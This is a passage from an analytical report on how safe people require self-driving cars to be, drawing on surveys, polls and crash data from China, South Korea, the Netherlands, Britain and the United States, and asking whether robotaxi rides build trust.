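Few people think about such risks in terms of lives saved. In the Chinese survey, cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save 900 lives a year per million people, while cutting it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million would save fewer than one. On the fitted curve, both cuts raise acceptance by about 17 points. The researchers warn that respondents' trouble with very small numbers could have distorted their answers.

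Assuming 50,000 trips in a lifetime, the risk of dying on a single trip is smaller still, about 1 in 29 million. To someone who values avoiding death at £2 million, removing that risk altogether is worth about 7 pence a trip, and making the car 10 times as safe as a human driver instead of 5 times is worth less than a penny. Taxi passengers in the Newcastle survey valued a minute of travel time at 20 pence. Someone who refuses to ride in a car twice as safe as a human driver is probably reacting to something other than expected harm, such as fear, loss of control or disbelief in the figures.

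All these answers are also hypothetical. Shariff's team calls this a notable limitation, since most respondents had never used the cars they were setting thresholds for.

### A lower figure from the Netherlands

Asking people to choose policies gives a lower multiple than asking about acceptable death rates. Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, asked Dutch people to choose among government policies for 2045, when half of all traffic would be automated. The policies differed in how much they cut travel time and in how many people died each year because of conventional vehicles, technical failures of automated vehicles, and deliberate misuse of automated vehicles, such as hacking.

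Among the 197 people who saw the real Dutch figures at the time (600 deaths a year from conventional vehicles and none from automated ones), a death caused by a technical failure counted 1.5 times as much as a death caused by a conventional vehicle, and a death caused by hacking counted 2.2 times as much. To offset the extra weight given to deaths from technical failures, automated vehicles would need to be only 1.5 times as safe as conventional ones. The researchers conclude that the Dutch public would already accept automated vehicles that halved road deaths. An earlier Dutch study by Overakker (2017) found weights of about 4 and 5.5, so the result depends a good deal on the study design.

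The figures may be lower partly because the Dutch participants saw both kinds of death side by side, while the respondents in China and South Korea saw only one. Seeing both makes it harder to treat them very differently. The Dutch participants were also choosing for a whole country, not deciding whether to get into a car. They were willing to trade lives for convenience, valuing a 10 percent cut in travel time about as much as avoiding 36 deaths a year from conventional vehicles.

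Huang and colleagues suspected that people give more weight to deaths in automated cars partly because there have been so few. They showed another 215 people an expert's forecast for 2045 that included between 80 and 170 deaths a year from technical failures. This group gave such deaths only 1.1 times as much weight as conventional ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from equal weight. The team predicts that the extra weight will shrink as crashes accumulate.

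The evidence for that prediction is mixed. The size of the forecast had a significant effect only after the researchers removed people who said they had not considered it, about 41 percent of the group. They didn't remove similar people from the group that saw the real figures, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

### Do low trusters name higher multiples?

None of these studies tested whether people who trust automated driving less require a larger safety improvement over human drivers. Shariff's team compared people by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not by trust.

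The closest evidence comes from the students in China and South Korea who imagined a taxi as safe as the average driver. Those who trusted the driving more tended to find the risk more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.43 in China and 0.28 in South Korea. This suggests that people with less trust would need a safer car to find the risk equally acceptable. But the correlations combine students who imagined a human driver with those who imagined a self-driving car, so they partly reflect the difference between the two vehicles. All the students also judged the same level of safety, so we can't tell from the results how much extra safety would make up for low trust.

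Greater safety might not make up for low trust at all. Suppose 60 percent of people with high trust would ride in a car twice as safe as a human driver, and each doubling of safety adds 5 percentage points. If people with low trust start at 45 percent and respond the same way, the car must be 16 times as safe as a human driver before 60 percent of them would ride. But if their share stays at 45 percent however safe the car is, because the rest don't believe the safety figures or don't want to ride without a driver, no multiple would be high enough.

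On a slider, someone who would never ride can only choose 100, which makes them look the same as someone with an extremely high threshold.

Researchers could separate them by telling randomly assigned groups that a car is between 1 and 100 times as safe as a human driver, then asking whether they would ride in it and how safe they believe it really is. They would have to measure trust before mentioning any figures. South Korean students rated their trust in a self-driving taxi at 6.02 out of 10 after reading that it was five times as safe as the average driver, and at 5.14 after reading that it was equally safe. Trust measured afterward would therefore partly reflect people's reaction to the figure.

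### Legal and expert standards

Experts also disagree about the right comparison. *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, acknowledges that there are "no universally accepted approaches" to evaluating the safety of automated driving. Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired. This is a stricter test than the average human driving record, which includes drunk and distracted driving.

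Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stronger standard from self-driving car safety researcher Philip Koopman, who compares the car with a "careful and competent" human driver who adapts to the situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same phrase, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The British standard doesn't translate directly into a multiple, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group. In the example of 100 drivers, if the 90 safer ones count as careful and competent, matching them takes a multiple of 2. But the standard can also apply to a single maneuver, so a car that speeds past a school at closing time fails it even if its overall crash record is excellent. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, for example if a car protects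 its passengers better than a human driver would but hits more cyclists.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by relatives of people killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Waymo's robotaxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That makes them about 3 times as safe by this measure, which would meet a threshold of 2 but not one of 4 or 10.

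Koopman also asks who should decide when a vehicle is safe enough, and on what evidence. Notes on his talk *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) list this question as the most important ethical issue in deployment. Surveys can measure what level of safety people will accept, but they can't determine how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on pedestrians who never agreed to it.

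### The cost of waiting

A high threshold can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer car off the road. In a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared policies that would allow automated vehicles once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. They estimated that the 10 percent policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for nearly perfect cars. The cars would begin saving lives sooner and would improve faster with experience on the road.

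Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people's belief that they drive better than average is delaying automated cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

The main argument against introducing cars that are only slightly safer is that people may not ride in them, and that early crashes could put people off better cars later. This matters because the number of lives saved depends on how much of the driving the cars do. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and cars that are 10 percent safer do 11 percent of the driving, the share of Americans who said they would ride in one. The cars save 40,000 × 0.11 × 0.10 = 440 lives a year. If later cars are 90 percent safer and do half the driving, they save 18,000 a year.

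Almost all the benefit therefore comes from reaching the later stage sooner. If early deployment brings that stage forward by five years, it saves about 90,000 lives, roughly as many as the first cars would save in two centuries. About the same number would be lost if a backlash against early crashes delayed it by five years. RAND and its critics disagree mainly about which outcome is more likely, and surveys and simulations provide little evidence on that question.

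There is some evidence for a backlash. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated vehicle rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, around the time of fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. They also cite experiments on betrayal aversion, in which people reacted especially badly when a product meant to protect them caused harm. People preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. Companies that promise safety above all may therefore make each crash more damaging, and Shariff's team suggests talking more about convenience.

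Another objection is ethical. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is strongest for pedestrians and other drivers, who haven't agreed to take part in a test of automated cars.

It is also hard to tell when a car has become 10 percent safer. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, a car that is 75 percent safer would have to drive about a billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is safer, and a car that is 10 percent safer would have to drive about 76 billion. Less serious crashes are much more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner, but only if cars that have fewer of them also kill fewer people. A regulator who followed RAND's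 advice would have to allow the cars on the road long before there were enough data on deaths to show that they were safer.

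## Do stated thresholds predict what people do when robotaxis arrive?

The safety thresholds people state in surveys are poor predictors of whether they will ride in a robotaxi. Waymo's robotaxis crash about a third as often as human drivers, which is close to what many people say they require, yet most Americans say they wouldn't ride in one. This seems to be mainly because few of them think the cars are safer than human drivers. Answers to direct questions about willingness to ride predict use somewhat better.

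### What the latest polls asked

From 1 to 5 May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 American adults whether they would want to ride in a driverless car if they had the opportunity. Thirteen percent said they definitely would, 19 percent said they probably would, and 55 percent said they probably or definitely would not (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Another 4 percent had already ridden in one.

Other American polls found similar levels of refusal with different wording. The motoring organization AAA polled 888 adults in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, and eDriving reports that 53 percent would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In a July 2025 Marist Poll of 1,542 adults, 56 percent said they were not very likely or not likely at all to try a self-driving taxi. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 53 percent said they would never ride in one.

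Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 23 percent said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car and 71 percent said they would not. A larger share, 32 percent, told YouGov they would ride in one, so some people are probably willing to ride even if it makes them uneasy.

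In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 Americans to choose between a human-driven taxi and a self-driving one with the same price and convenience, and 78 percent chose the human driver. A month earlier, 45 percent of Marist's respondents had said they were likely to try a self-driving taxi. These results are compatible, because a person may want to ride once out of curiosity and still prefer ordinary taxis. The YouGov result shows that most people need some extra benefit before they switch, but it doesn't measure how much.

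Attitudes vary somewhat between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85 percent said they would choose a human driver if price and convenience were the same. In an Ipsos (2026) survey across 31 countries, 36 percent said they would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36 percent said they would feel unsafe.

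In 2024 surveys from 29 countries, 57 percent of people were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Using these surveys, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*) estimate that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from AI, and that the rest comes from differences between people in the same country.

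South Koreans were consistently among the more comfortable, yet South Korea is one of the two countries where survey respondents demanded cars four to five times as safe. If a high safety multiple meant strong reluctance to ride, South Koreans should have been among the least comfortable. The multiple may reflect how people respond to tiny death rates on a questionnaire more than how reluctant they are to ride.

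### How many people ride

In spring 2026, Waymo offered rides in 11 American cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Gizmodo. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* puts Waymo's paid rides at nearly half a million a week.

Polls put the share of Americans who have ridden in a robotaxi at 4 percent (YouGov), 5 percent (Pew) and about 10 percent (Gallup, as cited by Gizmodo). Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports 7 percent, from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026.

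The highest figure, one in ten American adults or about 27 million people, is hard to reconcile with the number of rides. Waymo only recently reached half a million rides a week, which is 26 million a year, so the typical rider would have taken about one ride. Some rides carry several passengers, and other companies have also run robotaxis, but some respondents were probably still counting something else, such as a trip in a friend's Tesla with driver assistance on.

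In Los Angeles, robotaxi use lags far behind availability. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 county residents between 20 February and 10 May. Five percent had used a driverless ride service in the previous year, while 28 percent had used a service such as Uber or Lyft.

Robotaxi use in Los Angeles County was 5 percent, far below the third of Americans who say they would ride, but most Angelenos don't hail rides at all. If 36 percent of people are willing to use a robotaxi or already have, 28 percent hail rides, and the two are unrelated, then about 10 percent would be in both groups, twice the share who used one. Waymo also served only part of the county, so willingness may predict use better than these figures alone suggest.

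In YouGov's May poll, 19 percent of respondents thought driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and 3 percent of all respondents had ridden in one there. So about 16 percent of the people who believed they had access had used it. That is close to the 17 percent nationally who said they definitely would ride or already had, and much lower than the 36 percent that includes "probably". Perhaps "definitely" predicts use much better than "probably" does. But only about 33 people in the sample had ridden where they lived, and people in cities with robotaxis may differ from everyone else, so the match could be luck.

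Some people who trust robotaxis never get the chance to ride in one, because the services started in a few cities and aren't especially cheap. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 percent of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 percent of those 65 and older. The highest-income households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden as the lowest-income group.

### Do the cars already meet the thresholds?

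By some measures, stated thresholds do predict what people do when robotaxis arrive. Waymo's overall figure, about three times as safe as human drivers, includes minor crashes, which are hard to compare because many human drivers never report them.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reported that Waymo cars with no human at the wheel had 85 percent fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same cities. By this measure, the cars are nearly seven times as safe. However, the researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimate depends on a handful of cases.

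If the serious-injury figure holds up, Waymo's cars already exceed the injury multiples from the surveys in China and South Korea. Their overall crash figure falls just short of the multiple for property damage. Neither figure reaches the tenfold improvement that Families for Safe Streets wants.

The thresholds people state are usually about deaths, which are harder to compare because fatal crashes are rare. At the American rate of roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 fatal crashes over the distance that Kusano's team studied. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides average five miles, that would take more than two years of passenger trips. Even if its cars had a fatal crash rate 75 percent lower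 than human drivers, they would have only a 47 percent chance of driving that distance without a fatal crash.

The available evidence supports a strong claim about injuries and a much weaker one about deaths. Most people don't seem to make this distinction. When YouGov asked whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in, 65 percent chose the average person and 7 percent the driverless car. In a survey of Los Angeles residents, only 9 percent thought driverless cars were safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport.

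Someone might refuse to ride in a robotaxi because they require a car three times as safe as a human driver and think today's robotaxis are less safe than one. Someone else might believe the safety figures but refuse because they require a car a hundred times as safe. A poll about willingness to ride doesn't distinguish between them, but the answers about safety suggest that the first kind of person is much more common.

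Overconfidence in one's own driving explains little of this. YouGov found that 65 percent of respondents thought the average driver was safer than a robotaxi, and 72 percent thought they themselves were. Most people who think they drive more safely than a robotaxi therefore also seem to think the average driver does.

### Reasons that safety doesn't answer

In the March 2026 survey, 42 percent of respondents still rejected robotaxis when assured that they were 100 percent safe, according to CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem*. If all of them were among the 53 percent who had said they would never ride, perfect safety would persuade only about one in five refusers. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* also reports that distrust persisted even when people assumed perfect safety. Some respondents may not have believed the assurance, since it is hard to imagine a car that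 never crashes.

In the formula *B* > *k* × *R* + *F*, perfect safety sets *R* to zero. Anyone who still refuses has a fixed reluctance *F* larger than the benefit *B*, whatever their *k*. The survey therefore suggests that fixed reluctance, rather than the ratio of benefit to risk, is the obstacle for many people.

Jobs are a large part of that reluctance. In YouGov's survey, 59 percent of American respondents picked job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that picked technical malfunctions. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons' biggest fear about them is job losses. In a late-2021 survey of 4,631 adults, analyzed at the University of California San Diego, most worried about job losses and many about income inequality (HealthDay, 2026). Making the cars safer would not ease these worries and might make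 them worse by speeding up adoption.

Opposition can also come from distrust of the companies. In a Mass Transit article about a San Francisco Chronicle poll on Waymo, self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton says progressive opposition may reflect a general mistrust of corporations or a distaste for AI.

People also see fairly modest benefits. YouGov's respondents most often chose no tipping (45 percent), availability at all hours (40 percent) and no social interaction (34 percent) as advantages of driverless taxis. Only 17 percent chose fewer accidents and 7 percent a shorter trip. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), an April survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, 30 percent thought automated vehicles would never be valuable to them.

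Removing the driver can also make a ride safer from harassment or crime. In Los Angeles, 21 percent of women rated driverless services safe in this respect, compared with 13 percent for services with drivers. Yet Marist found that only 31 percent of American women would take a self-driving taxi, compared with 58 percent of men. For most women, fear of a crash or another objection seems to outweigh the advantage.

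People's answers also depend on what is at stake on a trip. JD Power found that 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food and 31 percent to transport children. The car is equally capable on both errands, but a crash with children aboard would do more harm. This fits the idea of a threshold that depends on expected harm, though the polls don't measure it.

### The same crash with and without a human driver

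In *Machines versus humans*, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) ran five experiments in which a total of 1,267 participants read short descriptions of a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human-driven one. Participants generally considered the crash more severe when the car was self-driving, whether the victim was injured or killed and whether that car or someone else had caused the crash.

Liu's team attributes the difference to the affect heuristic. People already felt worse about self-driving cars, so the crash upset them more, and they rated it more severe and less acceptable. Luo's simulator passengers lost little trust when traffic caused a delay. Passengers may be better able to see the cause than people who read about a crash, or a delay may be too mild to provoke the same feelings.

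People who judge a crash more severely don't always blame the machine more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The public could therefore underreact to a fault in a Level 2 car, where the driver is an obvious person to blame, and overreact to one in a robotaxi.

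On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car turning right off the Old Kent Road in London collided with an oncoming motorbike. According to a blog post by O'Malley (2026), many people on social media treated a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles are dangerous. A photograph can't show who was at fault or how often such collisions happen, and people who post about a crash are a poor sample of the public. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars, though Londoners also tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

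### Polls before and after two well-known crashes

Two crashes did the most to make automated driving look dangerous in the United States. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a human safety driver killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

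AAA has polled Americans about their fear of self-driving vehicles for long enough to compare earlier and later results. Fortune (2017) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) report the early figures. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* report later ones.

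| AAA poll | Share afraid | Crash since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber, March 2018 |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| 2025 | About 60% | |

Fear rose by 10 points around the time of the Uber death, which is more than chance should produce. If each poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points, as the 2025 one did, the margin for a difference between two polls would be about 6 points. The usual interpretation is that the crash frightened people, but the rise looks temporary. Fear had been even higher in early 2017, before the crash, and by 2022 it was far lower than before the crash.

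A year after the Uber death, only 19 percent of people in a poll reported by Insurance Journal (2019) were comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car. Still, 55 percent expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029.

The biggest rise in fear since then, from 55 to 68 percent, came before the Cruise crash. In the first AAA poll after the crash, fear was 2 points lower, well within the margin of error. AAA published that poll about five months after the crash, so it could have missed a sharp but brief reaction. The answers also may not be strictly comparable across the whole period, because the later polls sorted people into afraid, unsure and trusting.

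The Cruise crash had a lasting effect because of how the company and its regulators responded. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. People in San Francisco could no longer ride in Cruise's cars even if they still trusted them, an effect that studies of public opinion alone would miss.

Gradual changes in public attitudes matter more for adoption than the reaction to any one crash. *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies* (Bellon, 2020) reported that comfort with driverless transport was falling two years after the Uber death. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation, 2026) used surveys that asked drivers the same questions every summer. Comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the period, while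 comfort with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars declined.

That decline may partly reflect a change in whose answers were analyzed. The foundation included only drivers who reported some familiarity with vehicle automation. As robotaxis became news, that group presumably came to include more people who had only heard of them and who may always have been wary. The analysis used different households each year, so it can't show whether individual people changed their minds.

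More recent figures are flat or slightly better. JD Power's confidence index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was still 39 in 2026. Enthusiasm for driverless cars rose from 25 percent in September 2025 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025) to 32 percent in May 2026, a rise slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 5 points. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) also describes a public that may be warming to the technology but often isn't ready to let a car do the driving.

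Willingness to ride has not clearly risen. An earlier YouGov poll, taken when 3 percent had ridden in a driverless car, found 37 percent interested in riding and 52 percent not interested. In May 2026, 32 percent were interested and 55 percent were not. The wording differed a little, so the comparison shows only that interest did not surge. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that over 2026 the public's impression of Waymo worsened while more people considered using it.

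### Does riding build trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable riding in one than people who have not. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72 percent of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Pew found that 40 percent of riders and 5 percent of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable. Pew's figures are lower mainly because they leave out people who are only somewhat comfortable.

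Batur and Pendyala write that experience "shapes attitudes", but riders choose to ride, so they may have been comfortable beforehand. If riding had no effect on anyone, the 7 percent of adults who had ridden would be made up of 5 percent of adults who were already comfortable and 2 percent who weren't. About 25 percent of all adults are comfortable, so one in five of them would have ridden, compared with about one in 38 of the rest, making comfortable people about eight times as likely to ride.

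An eightfold difference is large but believable. In the same survey, people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree. ITS Digest's report on JD Power's first robotaxi study describes riders as early adopters of new technology. Self-selection alone could therefore explain the whole gap between 72 and 21 percent, although it probably doesn't.

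The evidence from people who live near robotaxis has a similar weakness. JD Power (2024) found that 76 percent of riders were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 percent of the general population. Non-riders in those cities hadn't chosen to see the cars, so they are a better test than riders of whether seeing robotaxis raises confidence. But companies don't choose cities at random, and they may prefer places where people already like new technology.

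In Texas, 36 percent of people polled in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston, according to Fox 4's *Poll* (2026). The poll came from Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, a campaign group with an interest in stricter rules. Waymo had been carrying passengers in Austin for longer than in Dallas or Houston, but it had also made conspicuous errors there. In 2025 the city's school district complained that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Familiarity may have raised trust by more than those errors lowered it, but Austin's residents may just as well have been more trusting from the start.

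Studies that measure the same people before and after a ride reduce this doubt. The motorway drivers who tried Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system trusted it more afterward, but they had volunteered, and they were not paying for a driverless trip in city traffic.

Everyone in Pew's February survey belongs to a panel that Pew surveys repeatedly, and about 250 of the 5,119 respondents had ridden in a robotaxi. If Pew asked the same people again in a year or two, it could compare the change in comfort among those who had since taken their first ride with the change among similar members who still hadn't ridden.

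Even if riding in robotaxis greatly increased trust, national polls would barely show it yet. If riding caused the entire difference between riders and non-riders, it would have raised the share of Americans who feel comfortable riding alone from 21 to about 25 percent. JD Power's flat confidence index is therefore not evidence that riding fails to build trust.

Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take control manually if something goes wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, so they seem to want a way to intervene even in a car they trust.

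### When people with low trust ride

People who had little trust in robotaxis but rode anyway could show whether experience changes their minds, but they are hard to identify in a one-time survey. Those who became comfortable after riding look the same as people who were comfortable all along. The rest are among the 28 percent of Batur and Pendyala's riders who would not feel comfortable riding alone, a group that also includes anyone whose trust fell because of a bad ride.

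In theory, people with low trust should gain more trust from a good ride, because they expect less and have more room to improve. Manchon's distrustful drivers did gain more trust than the trustful ones during a simulated drive, but partly through regression to the mean. They were also in the simulator because researchers had invited them, so the result doesn't show whether distrustful people would choose to ride in a robotaxi.

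People who distrust robotaxis but choose to ride in one are probably unlike the larger number who stay away. They might be stranded after the last bus, for example, or sharing a car that a friend ordered. Even if their trust rose a lot after the ride, that would be weak evidence that the same would happen to everyone who now refuses.
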